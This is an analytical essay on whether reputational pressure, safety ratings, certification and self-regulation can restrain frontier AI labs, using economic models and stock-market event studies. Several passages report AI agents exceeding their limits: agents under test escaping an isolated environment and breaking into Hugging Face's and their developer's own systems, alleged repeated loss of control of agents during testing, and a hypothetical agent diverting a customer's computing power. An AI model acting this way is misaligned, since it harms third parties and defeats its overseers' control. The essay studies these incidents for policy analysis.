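# Can reputational costs discipline AI labs? The evidence from ratings, certification and industry self-regulation

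## Reputational cost, harm to outsiders, and the systems that score firms

A company's reputation is what the people who deal with it expect from it, such as working products or honest accounts. Economists and legal scholars study reputation as a form of discipline. A firm that cheats can lose customers or pay more for its loans, and the prospect of either may keep it honest even where no regulator is watching. Governments rely on this effect when they publish hygiene grades for restaurants or name companies that broke the rules.

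The same idea now comes up in debates about AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Labs publish safety policies, and outside groups have begun to grade them. The effect of these policies and grades on a lab's conduct depends on how much a bad reputation hurts the lab and whether it will let anyone score it. The two are linked, because a firm that loses little from a bad reputation also gains little from a good grade, and so has little reason to let outsiders grade it.

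### What counts as a reputational cost

The usual definition of reputational cost comes from the work of Jonathan Karpoff, a finance economist at the University of Washington. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimates what shareholders lose when regulators catch a firm falsifying its accounts. It counts as reputational loss the part that comes from lower future sales and from higher costs of contracting and borrowing. A reputational cost is therefore the value a firm loses because its counterparties offer worse terms or leave. A counterparty is anyone who trades with the firm, including staff, suppliers, lenders and investors as well as customers.

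Karpoff works through an example in *Corporate Reputation Roundtable* (2013), a set of short essays by Balleisen, Clarke and colleagues. From 1997, the copier company Xerox booked all the expected payments on a lease as soon as a customer signed it. By October 1999, this had inflated the company's market value by about $1 billion. When the practice was exposed, Xerox lost $5 billion. Removing the inflated value accounted for $1 billion of that, and fines and a class action settlement accounted for another $500 million. Karpoff attributes the remaining $3.5 billion to reputation, because investors expected Xerox to sell less and operate less well now that people knew what it had done. But since the reputational loss is calculated as a remainder, it includes the effect of anything else investors learned at the same time. Xerox's first announcement was that its quarterly earnings would miss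 projections, so some of the fall may reflect a weak business more than broken trust.

Bad publicity differs from reputational cost. A company can spend weeks on the front pages and bear no reputational cost if its customers, employees and lenders all stay on the same terms, even if its managers dislike the coverage. It can also bear a reputational cost without any publicity, as when a bank doubts its accounts and raises the interest rate on a loan.

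The definition also excludes fines, damages and clean-up bills, even when they follow from the same scandal. If a share price drops because investors expect a fine, the deterrent comes from the fine and would disappear if the government abolished such fines.

### Harm to counterparties and harm to everyone else

Karpoff illustrates where reputation fails with an electroplating firm whose waste hurts fishermen. The fishermen buy nothing from the firm, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Its customers get parts that are as well plated as before, and perhaps slightly cheaper, because proper disposal costs money. Economists call this kind of third-party harm an externality.

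In the roundtable by Balleisen and colleagues, Karpoff describes how employees at a subsidiary of Tyco International dumped wastewater containing lead, copper and oil into the public treatment systems of two Connecticut cities between 1999 and 2001, then altered samples and falsified reports to hide it. Tyco eventually faced stiff fines, but it did not lose sales and its suppliers did not charge it more. This is only one company, but Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found the same pattern across many polluters. The fall in market value was about the size of the legal penalty, so reputational damage can explain little of the loss.

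The economists John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo draw the same distinction, and explain it, in VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*. Customers or investors whose confidence a firm abuses have reason to expect worse treatment next time, so they adjust, but a firm's trading partners have no such reason when it profits at the expense of strangers. The economists found that the share prices of British firms fit this explanation, and they conclude that regulators should penalise wrongs against third parties much more heavily, because the market will add no penalty of its own to the fine.

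Harming outsiders can still damage a firm's reputation with its customers and employees. A customer who learns that managers falsified water samples may start to doubt the firm's product tests too. Some people also care enough about strangers to make sacrifices for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compliance and Reputation in the Era of Interconnected Stakeholders* (2025) takes this more hopeful view, but argues that such pressure works best in reasonably competitive markets, where employees can find other jobs and customers can buy rival products. Campaigners can also try to create the pressure deliberately. *Private Politics and Public Interest* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2014) models an activist who attacks a firm's reputation until the firm restrains itself. In the paper's central case, the campaign leaves society better off when the firm cares intensely about its reputation and the harm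 to outsiders is large, provided the activist is not too zealous. The first condition matters a great deal for AI labs, because a campaign can pressure a lab only if the lab stands to lose something from a damaged reputation.

### AI harms sorted by victim

A chatbot that misleads its own user harms a counterparty. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, tested chatbots on questions about the 2026 US elections. In its report *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of the answers to generic English prompts were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and ISD judged that 12% could mislead people in a way that affected their ability to vote. One chatbot, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Eight states allege graver harm to users, including dangerous medical advice, in lawsuits against OpenAI (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying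 ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). On Karpoff's account, reputation should discipline labs in such cases because a user who gets a bad answer can move to a competitor, but the user has to notice that the answer was bad. Someone who followed outdated advice on postal voting may never connect the rejected ballot with the chatbot.

The victim of a deepfake, a synthetic image or video of a real person, may never have used the product that made it. In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok a feature for altering images. Users of the social network X, which has Grok built in, soon found that they could use it to undress people in photographs without their consent. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, puts the number of resulting sexualised images in the millions, mainly of women and girls. In one case abusers used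 a teenager's school yearbook and homecoming photos.

The users who requested the images got what they asked for. Virginia and Oregon are suing SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Virginia alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in permitting such images, and Dupré notes that Musk praised a jump in X's user growth during the same weeks. If the images and the growth were connected, the market rewarded the harm with more users even while the publicity was terrible. The company says that the users broke its terms and worked around its safeguards, and that it acted promptly to tighten those safeguards.

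An attack on another company by an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) is also third-party harm, at least at first. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or how its products worked. OpenAI's customers therefore had no harm of their own to react to.

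The Hugging Face case did give OpenAI's customers information about its agents. A business that lets those agents work inside its network has reason to ask whether they would stay within bounds there, so the case is less like the electroplater's waste than it first appears. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems, which gives the company a reason to prevent a repeat regardless of its reputation.

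The remaining case is a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the lab's customers, staff and investors. Even they each gain little by insisting on caution. Suppose a corporate customer could slightly lower the chance of a global disaster by moving to a more careful and more expensive lab. It would pay the whole difference in price but benefit no more from the added safety than countless firms and households that paid nothing. It would also still be in danger, because the careless lab threatens its former customers as much as its present ones. And customers normally punish a firm after the harm, when a large enough catastrophe may have left no market in which to do it.

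One reply is that dangerous behaviour and merely annoying behaviour often have the same source. An agent that diverts a customer's computing power to an unauthorised task wastes money, and the same behaviour is a warning about what a more capable agent might do. Customers will pay to avoid the waste, and in fixing it the lab may also reduce the danger. How much protection this provides depends on how much of the catastrophic risk appears early as everyday unreliability. Customer pressure would not reduce failures that stay invisible in ordinary use.

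Many AI harms affect both users and outsiders. The state lawsuits that Boone (2026) summarises in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia in its users and coached people to kill themselves or to hurt or kill others. When wrong voting information makes a user lose their vote, the election also becomes slightly less accurate for everyone else.

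Lawyers have their own reasons to treat harm to outsiders as harm to customers. Oregon and Virginia accuse Musk's companies of misleading consumers about safety, though the people in the pictures suffered the worst injuries. In its suit over the attack on Hugging Face, California calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and the company a public nuisance. Such suits can make harming outsiders costly for a firm, but through the law rather than its reputation. California is asking a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away profits, which could happen even if no customers left.

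### Ratings, certification and self-regulation

Reputation can discipline a firm only if its counterparties know something about its conduct, and most of them cannot inspect it themselves. Three kinds of scheme are meant to provide this information. A rating is a graded public judgement of a firm or product, made with or without the firm's consent. Certification is an assessor's statement that a firm or product meets a standard, given on a pass-or-fail basis. Self-regulation consists of rules that an industry or a single firm writes and enforces for itself. The schemes differ in who starts them, who pays, whether the firm can refuse, and what happens after a bad result.

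| | Who starts it | Who pays | Can the firm refuse? | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Often an outsider, such as a charity, newspaper or government; sometimes the firm | Donors, readers or taxpayers; in some markets the firm | Not if the rater uses public information, though the firm can withhold the rest | A low grade in public, which hurts only if counterparties act on it |
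| Certification | Usually the firm, often because a buyer, insurer or law asks for it | Usually the firm | Yes, unless a law or a large buyer insists | No certificate; outsiders may never learn that the firm tried and failed |
| Self-regulation | The industry or the firm | The members, or the single firm | Yes, by staying out or leaving | Whatever the members agreed, from expulsion to nothing |

Real schemes don't always fit these rows neatly. A company that issues bonds normally chooses and pays the agency that grades them (the issuer-pays model), so credit ratings share the main weakness of certificates, which is that the assessor's income depends on the firm it assesses. Among AI labs, the safety indexes published by outside groups are ratings. A frontier safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, is self-regulation by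 one firm, and that firm can usually rewrite it.

When a voluntary label is easy to get and lightly checked, worse firms have the most to gain from it and tend to sign up, which economists call adverse selection. A firm may also adopt a code without changing what it does, which is called symbolic adoption. Ratings that don't need a firm's consent avoid both problems, but the raters know less about what happens inside the firm.

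The historian Edward Balleisen describes an extreme case of the consequences in the same roundtable. In December 1894 the US Postmaster General issued a fraud order against Richard Sears, then a young mail-order merchant, over promotions that resembled lotteries. Under such an order, clerks stamped letters to the firm "FRAUDULENT" in red and sent them back. Sears got bankers and politicians to vouch for him, hurried to Washington, and escaped by promising to reform his marketing. He had not applied for this judgement and could not decline it. The stamp shamed him in front of his customers and the returned mail stopped their orders from reaching him, so the episode cannot show how much shame alone would have moved him.

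Early car safety is a milder example. In the same collection, Sally Clarke finds that before 1920 no major American carmaker tried on its own initiative to build a reputation for safety, although cars were more dangerous in 1910 than in the 1960s. Safety improved anyway, because private and public bodies, including the insurance industry's Underwriters' Laboratories and state motor vehicle administrations, forced the largest companies to change their designs. Insurers pay for accidents, including those that hurt pedestrians, so they had a reason to care about harms that a car buyer might overlook.

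Outsiders often cannot tell the firms in an industry apart, so one firm's scandal damages the reputation of the rest. *Banks' Reputation Commons* treats self-regulation as an attempt to protect this shared reputation. But each firm would rather leave the work to the others, and the chapter ends by proposing research into stronger enforcement, including independent certification and partnerships with government.

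Refusal to share information is a particular problem with AI labs, because much of what a grader would want to know is held inside the company: test results, incident records and models that the public has never used. Even legal compulsion may not produce it. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI officials said the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI then answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the company has dealt constructively with the attorney general and has published technical and independent reports on the incident. No court has yet settled the dispute. A private group that wants to grade a lab cannot issue subpoenas, so it has to rely on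 a questionnaire and whatever the lab chooses to publish.

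## Models of when reputation deters misconduct and when firms avoid being scored

A lab that receives a safety questionnaire must decide whether to answer it and whether to operate as its answers describe. Economic models treat both decisions as a comparison of money gained and money lost. These models leave out too much to predict what a particular company will do, but they show which quantities matter and which of those are smaller when the people harmed don't do business with the company.

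### The honesty condition

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality until after they have bought, but they freely share everything they learn, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. Managers care only about the firm's wealth.

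Even well-informed customers can't deter a firm from cheating unless it has something to lose. Under perfect competition, the price only covers the cost of production, so a firm loses no profit when its future sales vanish. It does better to make the cheap version, sell it once at the price of the good one, and leave. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality they can check. Firms therefore make good products only when they can sell them for more than they cost to make. In Klein and Leffler's model, this future premium, discounted to its value today, must exceed the one-time gain from cheating. Spending on things the firm can't resell, such as brand advertising, also helps, because a firm caught cheating loses that investment. Klein and Leffler trace the idea of such a premium to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because people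 had to trust them with precious metals.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also finds that good products must sell at a premium. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), contains a short derivation of its size. Let p be the price of a good product, c the cost of making it, c₀ the cost of the worst product the market allows, and r the interest rate per period. A firm that stays honest forever earns p − c in every period, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. A firm that cheats once and leaves earns p − c₀. Honesty pays when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

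p ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

If the good product costs $10 to make, the bad one costs $6, and the interest rate is 10%, the price has to be at least $10.40 to deter cheating. A 40-cent premium on every future sale is just enough to offset the $4 saved by cheating once.

The premium grows quickly when customers are slow to notice cheating. Shapiro shows that a low chance of detection works like a higher interest rate. If customers have only a one in ten chance of learning the true quality in any period, r is in effect ten times as large, and the premium rises from 40 cents to $4. Long delays in detection have a similar effect. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of something buyers struggle to detect even after purchase. Minimum standards lower the premium. If a law raises the cost of making the worst permitted product to $8, cheating saves only $2, and the necessary premium halves. In this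 model, regulation makes reputation work better because the firm gains less by cheating.

For an AI lab, the premium may include an advantage in attracting talented staff and customers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expected that a reputation for safe development would probably bring this advantage, and that safety research would make embarrassing incidents less likely. They based these expectations on reasoning rather than measurement. They also left the values of a lab's leaders out of their analysis, partly because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise. Klein and Leffler assume that managers have no such values, so a lab whose managers would be careful anyway needs a smaller premium than their formula implies.

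Neither model has a place for people who never trade with the firm. A simple extension, which goes beyond what either paper proves, can add them. Let G be the one-time gain from misconduct, F the value today of the future premium, d the chance that people find out, and h the share of the harm that falls on counterparties. If counterparties withdraw their trust in proportion to their own share of the harm, reputation deters the firm when:

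d × h × F > G

Suppose F = 100, G = 20 and d = 0.5. If all the harm falls on customers, the expected loss is 50 and the firm behaves. If 40% falls on them, the firm is indifferent. At 10% the expected loss is 5, a quarter of the gain, and as h approaches zero the deterrent disappears, however valuable the firm's reputation is. With a legal penalty P, the expected loss becomes d × (hF + P), so only the expected penalty deters purely external harm. This fits Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's finding on polluters.

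The assumption of proportional distrust is crude, because harm to outsiders can also give customers reason to worry, as the attack on Hugging Face did. It is safer to treat h as the fraction of the premium that counterparties would withdraw. That fraction is probably small for harm to outsiders, but not necessarily zero.

### Joining, cheating or staying out

A public score can raise d, because people learn things from it that they would otherwise miss. But if the scheme is voluntary, the firm chooses between joining and complying, joining and cheating, and staying out.

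Let v be the value of a good score and s the penalty for staying out, which arises if buyers or officials treat unscored firms worse. Complying with the standard costs k, and the assessment costs a. A firm that joins without complying saves k, but with probability d it is exposed, in which case it forfeits v and loses a further L. Compared with staying out, joining and complying yields v + s − k − a, while joining and cheating yields (1 − d)v + s − dL − a.

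The table shows the results for v = 10, k = 15, a = 1 and L = 25. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real firm.

| Penalty for staying out (s) | Chance of exposure (d) | Comply | Join and cheat | Stay out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −6 | −8.5 | 0 | Stay out |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | Comply |
| 8 | 0.1 | 2 | 13.5 | 0 | Join and cheat |
| 0 | 0.1 | −6 | 5.5 | 0 | Join and cheat |

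Compliance beats staying out when s is greater than k + a − v, which is 6 here. It beats cheating when d(v + L) is greater than k, which here requires a chance of exposure above about 43%. The penalty for staying out, s, doesn't affect the choice between complying and cheating, because any firm that joins escapes it. Pressure to take part therefore brings firms into a scheme but does not make them comply. For example, a large customer that insists on a certificate but never asks how the auditor works raises s but not d. If audits are strict but nobody has to join, the firm stays out, as in the top row.

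Suppose a firm is already careful and has a compliance cost of only 3. It joins and complies in all four cases. Under a strict voluntary scheme, buyers can therefore distinguish the careful firm, which has the label, from the careless one, which doesn't, but the scheme changes neither firm's conduct. Under light checks, both firms carry the label. Buyers who realise this will pay less for it, so v falls for the honest firm too. This is adverse selection, and the evidence for it comes from studies of real voluntary codes.

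The problem is worse when the harm falls on outsiders, because both v and L depend on how counterparties react. If the score concerns dangers to strangers, v might be only 2 and L only 5. Their sum is then 7, below the compliance cost of 15, so a firm does better by cheating than by complying even if it is certain to be exposed. Raising s can only turn a firm that stays out into one that joins and cheats. Something other than reputation, such as a legal penalty for false safety claims, would have to raise L.

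A scheme's designers can also attract more firms by publishing less detail. *Coarse Grades* analyses this choice for certification that costs the applicant something. If a certifier publishes exact marks, a mediocre firm gains little from a mediocre mark and stays away. Under a pass/fail scheme, the same firm can share a grade with better ones, so it has more reason to pay for the assessment. At the margin, the extra participants add more information than the coarser grades remove, and under plausible conditions the most informative scheme reports only whether the firm passed. This suggests that a detailed index that needs AI labs' cooperation may get it from only a few. The argument does not apply where raters can grade a lab from public evidence without its cooperation, and it does not cover firms that cheat after passing.

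### Whether silence should count as bad news

So far s has been imposed from outside, but a well-known result from 1981 implies that it should arise by itself and that nearly every firm should want to disclose its score.

Suppose ten firms each have a different safety score from 1 to 10, and each can prove its own score for free. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the firms with 6 or more gain by publishing. Buyers then know that any silent firm has 5 at most and assume an average of 3, so the firms with 4 and 5 gain by publishing too. The firm with 3 publishes next, then the firm with 2. Only the firm with 1 has no reason to publish, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

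*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product but cannot lie. In equilibrium, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) reaches a similar conclusion. If this reasoning holds for AI labs, they would choose to complete safety index questionnaires, because readers would treat a blank one as close to the worst possible answer.

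Real sellers often stay silent, and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat why they do so as one of the field's main theoretical questions. Milgrom himself says that disclosure requires, among other conditions, that communication be free and that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. His model also rules out false reports, which he justifies by product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that even when disclosure is free and truthful, a firm may prefer silence whether its quality is high or low if products have several attributes and customers want different things.

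AI labs fail these conditions in several ways. Disclosure can hurt them. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing safety research can help competitors or people who want to defeat a model's safeguards. These are legitimate reasons not to publish, but a careless lab can give them as easily as a careful one. Outsiders also usually don't know which tests a lab has run, so they can't tell whether it left a test out of its report or never ran it. Finally, Milgrom's model assumes that evidence can't be faked, but a lab can misreport its own tests unless someone checks.

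The disclosure result also depends on buyers caring about what is withheld, and they have less reason to care when the harm falls on third parties. Milgrom's buyer is sceptical of silence because a bad product is worth less to them. A company choosing a coding assistant has the same reason to be suspicious if the supplier won't discuss reliability or data security. It has much less reason to care about a missing test of whether the assistant can help someone make biological weapons, since the assistant will write the same code either way. If buyers don't mark down a lab for staying silent, s stays near zero and the unravelling never starts. The disclosure result is therefore more convincing for the qualities users pay for than for the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

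### Games with users, developers and the media

Buyers rarely read safety reports and are more likely to hear about a dangerous product from a journalist or a social media post. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when such coverage is the only thing that restrains developers.

In each round of the game, a user meets a developer whose product is either safe or unsafe. The user gains by adopting a safe product and loses by adopting an unsafe one. Some users always adopt and some never do. Some follow a careless outlet whose recommendations are no better than a coin toss, and others pay to follow a good outlet that is right with probability q. The developer earns b whenever someone adopts its product and pays an extra c to make it safe. Over time, players copy strategies that earn more.

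If every user follows the good outlet, a safe developer earns qb − c on average. An unsafe one slips past the outlet's mistakes with probability 1 − q and earns (1 − q)b. Safety therefore pays when:

(2q − 1)b > c

With b = 4 and c = 1, the outlet's accuracy must exceed 0.625, or five correct judgements out of eight. An outlet that guesses has q = 0.5, which makes the left side zero, so it gives developers no incentive no matter how large the market is.

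But users don't all keep following the good outlet. Once most products are safe, paying for advice looks like a waste, and users who adopt everything do better. Their trust makes unsafe development profitable again. Harmed users then return to the good outlet, and the cycle repeats. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran their equations from more than a million starting mixes of strategies, and in 38.6% of them the market collapsed into a state where every developer was unsafe and no user adopted anything. In one setting, a market that started with half its developers safe kept cycling, while one that started with 45% safe collapsed. In separate simulations of small populations, where players occasionally try a strategy at random, safe development recovered even after a complete collapse.

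The paper opens with three cases in which coverage changed a company's behaviour. Google adjusted its search summaries after one suggested putting glue on pizza. Apple apologised and changed its policy after the *Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. OpenAI dropped contract terms that stopped departing employees from criticising it. The coverage concerned the treatment of users in the first two cases and staff in the third. Both groups are counterparties of the company, the only kind of victim in the model. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues state that the model covers harm to the immediate user and leaves out consequences for society at large.

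Changing that assumption overturns the result, though this is an extension of the game that the paper does not test. Suppose an unsafe product benefits its user as much as a safe one, and the harm falls on someone who never used it. Paying for a recommendation then gains the user nothing, so every self-interested user adopts everything. A developer earns b − c from a safe product and b from an unsafe one, so unsafe development earns c more, even when journalism is perfectly accurate.

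Users who care about strangers can restore some of the pressure. Suppose a fraction m of users follow the accurate outlet out of conscience while the rest adopt everything. The condition becomes m(2q − 1)b > c. With the same b and c and an outlet that is right nine times in ten, about 31% of users would have to give up a useful product for the sake of other people. That is possible, but it requires much more of users than the original game, in which they only protect themselves.

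The outlets need a reason to investigate as well. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, treat commentators as self-interested players alongside users, developers and regulators. A commentator can pay a cost c_I to investigate and get the answer right, or save the money and be wrong with probability p_w. A correct recommendation brings a reputational benefit b_I, and a wrong one brings a loss c_w. If a fraction y of users act on recommendations, investigating pays when:

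y × p_w × (b_I + c_w) > c_I

Suppose everyone listens, guessing is wrong half the time, and the benefit and the loss are both 1. A commentator will then spend up to 1 on an investigation. If an investigation costs 5, the benefit and the loss must add up to more than 10. Balabanova and colleagues found that factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development rose when commentators had little reputation at stake. They also found that developers chose safety, even without an effective regulator, when commentators reliably investigated them. When they gave the four roles to language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, the models playing commentators also investigated if the reputational benefit was high enough. This adds little evidence, because the prompts spelled out the payoffs and told the models to maximise them.

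When the harm falls on outsiders, y is the weakest part of this condition. Users who face no danger have little reason to act on warnings, so a commentator who serves only them has little reason to investigate. Newspapers have other readers, including voters and officials, which probably explains much of the reporting on harms that customers ignore. But these readers put pressure on a lab more through politics and law than through lost sales. Professional graders, such as credit rating agencies, depend on their own reputations in the same way.

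### When the harm exceeds what the firm is worth

All these models assume that the firm can lose as much as the formula requires, but a firm can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it owes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that the developers of the most advanced AI are judgment-proof when it comes to catastrophes. For scale, Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States.

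Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could take a precaution that cuts the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one percentage point. On average, the precaution saves society $160 billion, but it saves the company's owners at most $10 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. A company that considers only its owners' losses therefore won't spend more than $10 billion on it. Harm beyond $1 trillion adds no deterrence, since a $2 trillion disaster would already leave shareholders with nothing. Reputation doesn't raise this limit, because the profits a firm expects from its good name are already part of its value and would be lost if damages bankrupted it.

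Friedman adds that competition has the same effect. If the first lab to release a very capable system wins a large and lasting share of the market, the gain from cutting corners is also large. That would raise G in the honesty condition, while the loss can't grow to match it.

Friedman proposes making the other labs pay whatever damages the responsible lab can't, each in proportion to how risky it is, judged by measures such as computing power and AI revenue. One objection is that a lab will take more risks if its rivals cover part of the bill. Friedman answers that the rivals could pay only after the responsible lab has exhausted its own funds, though this might mean bankrupting a company whose expertise is needed to contain the damage. The scheme also depends on courts finding labs liable, and damages would still be capped, though at the industry's combined wealth rather than one lab's.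 The scheme might be most useful before any disaster, because a lab that may have to pay for a competitor's catastrophe has a financial reason, which most of the competitor's customers lack, to find out how careful that competitor is.

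## Stock-market studies of what misconduct costs a firm

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years. If customers are about to leave or lenders to charge more, the price should drop as soon as investors realise it, long before the lost sales appear in the accounts. Economists therefore use falls in share prices to estimate the cost of a damaged reputation, which the models of honest dealing include as a variable with no assigned value.

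### How an event study works

An event study measures how a share price moves, relative to the market, when news breaks. The researcher finds the day on which the public learned of the misconduct and estimates what the share would have done that day without the news. The usual guide is the share's own history. A regression over roughly the previous year gives two numbers: β, which measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α, its average daily drift. If R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's, the abnormal return is:

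AR = R − (α + βM)

Suppose a firm is worth $10 billion, its β is 1.2 and its α is zero. The market rises by 0.5% on the day of the news, and the firm's shares fall by 4%. Without the news the shares would probably have risen by 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −4.6%, a loss of $460 million. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over two or three days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to digest it. They also average the results across many firms, so that unrelated news mostly cancels out.

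Some of this fall has nothing to do with reputation. Investors expect fines, damages and clean-up bills, and if the firm had falsified its accounts, its price was too high to begin with. The researcher subtracts both:

reputational loss = abnormal fall in value − legal costs − earlier inflation

In Karpoff's Xerox example, subtracting $1.039 billion of inflation and $0.523 billion of legal costs from the $5.0 billion loss leaves about $3.44 billion, or 69%, as damage to reputation. (A chart in the same essay gives slightly different amounts.)

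Lost reputation is estimated as a remainder, so it includes any error in the other terms. If investors expected a $1 billion fine and the court later imposed half of that, the other $500 million counts as lost reputation. So do the profits from misconduct that the firm now has to give up. The remainder also includes what the firm spends on new managers and tighter controls, which is easier to defend. Alexander and Arlen's *Does Conviction Matter?* treats the cost of such reforms as a reputational sanction because the firm is paying to win back trust. Leaks can make the estimate too low, because rumours may have pushed the share price down before the day of the announcement.

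### False accounts and pollution

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied the method to firms that US authorities pursued for false accounts. They collected all 585 enforcement actions begun between 1978 and 2002. On average, the firms lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. Legal penalties explained 8.8% of the loss, the correction of inflated prices explained 24.5%, and the remaining two-thirds was reputational. A firm worth $1 billion would therefore lose $380 million, about $250 million of it due to reputation. According to Karpoff's later survey of the field, this breakdown is based on 384 of the cases.

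The authorities obtained a fine or civil settlement from the firm in only 231 of the 585 cases, and legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was due to lost reputation. Court records alone would therefore greatly understate what the misconduct cost. The reputational loss was larger at firms that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning promises that a court can't easily enforce. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this pattern, which makes it more likely that the $2.71 measures lost trust.

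Whether such losses deter fraud depends on the chance of getting caught. As a rough guide, Karpoff and colleagues report that the number of enforcement actions was about 40% of the number of firms that restated their accounts over the same years. If 40% were the true chance of exposure, a firm could expect to lose about $1.23 for each dollar it faked, on top of the inflation itself. This estimate is very uncertain, because some restatements correct honest mistakes and many firms that the authorities caught never restated anything. A heavy penalty can also backfire, because a firm that expects serious reputational damage may avoid steps that would expose its own misconduct, as Alexander and Arlen point out. An AI lab has the same reason not to run a test that might produce an embarrassing result.

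False accounts hurt investors, who are counterparties, whereas pollution mostly hurts other people. Karpoff and colleagues (2005) studied 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000 and found that polluters lose little beyond their legal penalties. They measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report of each violation, and had documented fines for 148 of them. Firms with larger penalties lost more value, as one would expect if investors were mainly estimating the legal bill. *Effects of Harmful Environmental Events on Reputations of Firms* (Jones and Rubin, 2001) had already found no general loss of reputation among oil and electric power companies after environmental accidents.

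These violations are old, and consumers and investors talk much more about the environment than they did in the 1980s. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) therefore repeated the work in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the original result, and then studied more recent violations. Share prices fell less than before, even though the average legal penalty had grown, and the reputational part of the fall was still statistically indistinguishable from zero. So if attitudes have changed, the change doesn't show up in the average case. But the average covers hundreds of violations, many of which few people heard about, so a handful of firms could still have suffered badly.

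### British fines with a single announcement

Accounting fraud and pollution have different victims, but different agencies also police them, often in different industries. American cases come out in pieces over several years, so researchers have to add up many price movements and may miss some. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in the full study behind their VoxEU article, found a setting that avoids most of these problems.

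Between 2001 and early 2011, British regulators normally kept an investigation into a financial firm secret until it was over, then published one statement giving the offence, the fine and any compensation. Shareholders rarely sued, so investors did not have to estimate the cost of lawsuits as well. The study started with 341 press statements. It excluded individuals and unlisted companies, then cases where news had leaked, where the amount of compensation was unclear, or where something else happened to the firm at the same time, which left 40 cases. In 26 of them, the firm had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14, the harm fell on third parties, as when a bank failed to check for money laundering.

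| Average, as a share of the firm's market value | Abnormal return over three days | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |
| Harm to customers or investors (26) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Harm to third parties (14) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

The study's best-known result is that reputational losses are about nine times the fine. That ratio covers all 40 cases and leaves out compensation. When compensation is added to the fine, the reputational loss is about five times what the firm had to pay. Among the 26 firms that harmed customers or investors, the reputational loss is nearly 18 times the fine alone.

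The firms that harmed third parties paid higher fines on average, yet their share prices rose slightly, though the rise is statistically no different from zero. Armour, Mayer and Polo suggest that, if the rise is real, investors may have been relieved that the regulator had found nothing worse. They also checked whether share prices fell in the customer cases only because the firms had to give up a profitable practice. The falls were no larger after offences that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, than after offences that hadn't, such as poor protection of customers' data.

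However, the study covers only 14 cases, and the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so it could have missed a modest reputational loss. Half of the cases were failures to report transactions to the regulator, an offence that would anger few people outside finance. The study is good evidence that a firm can break rules that protect outsiders without losing its customers' trust, but much weaker evidence about harms that outrage the public, because the sample contains nothing like an oil spill.

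### BP's petrol stations and Volkswagen's diesel cars

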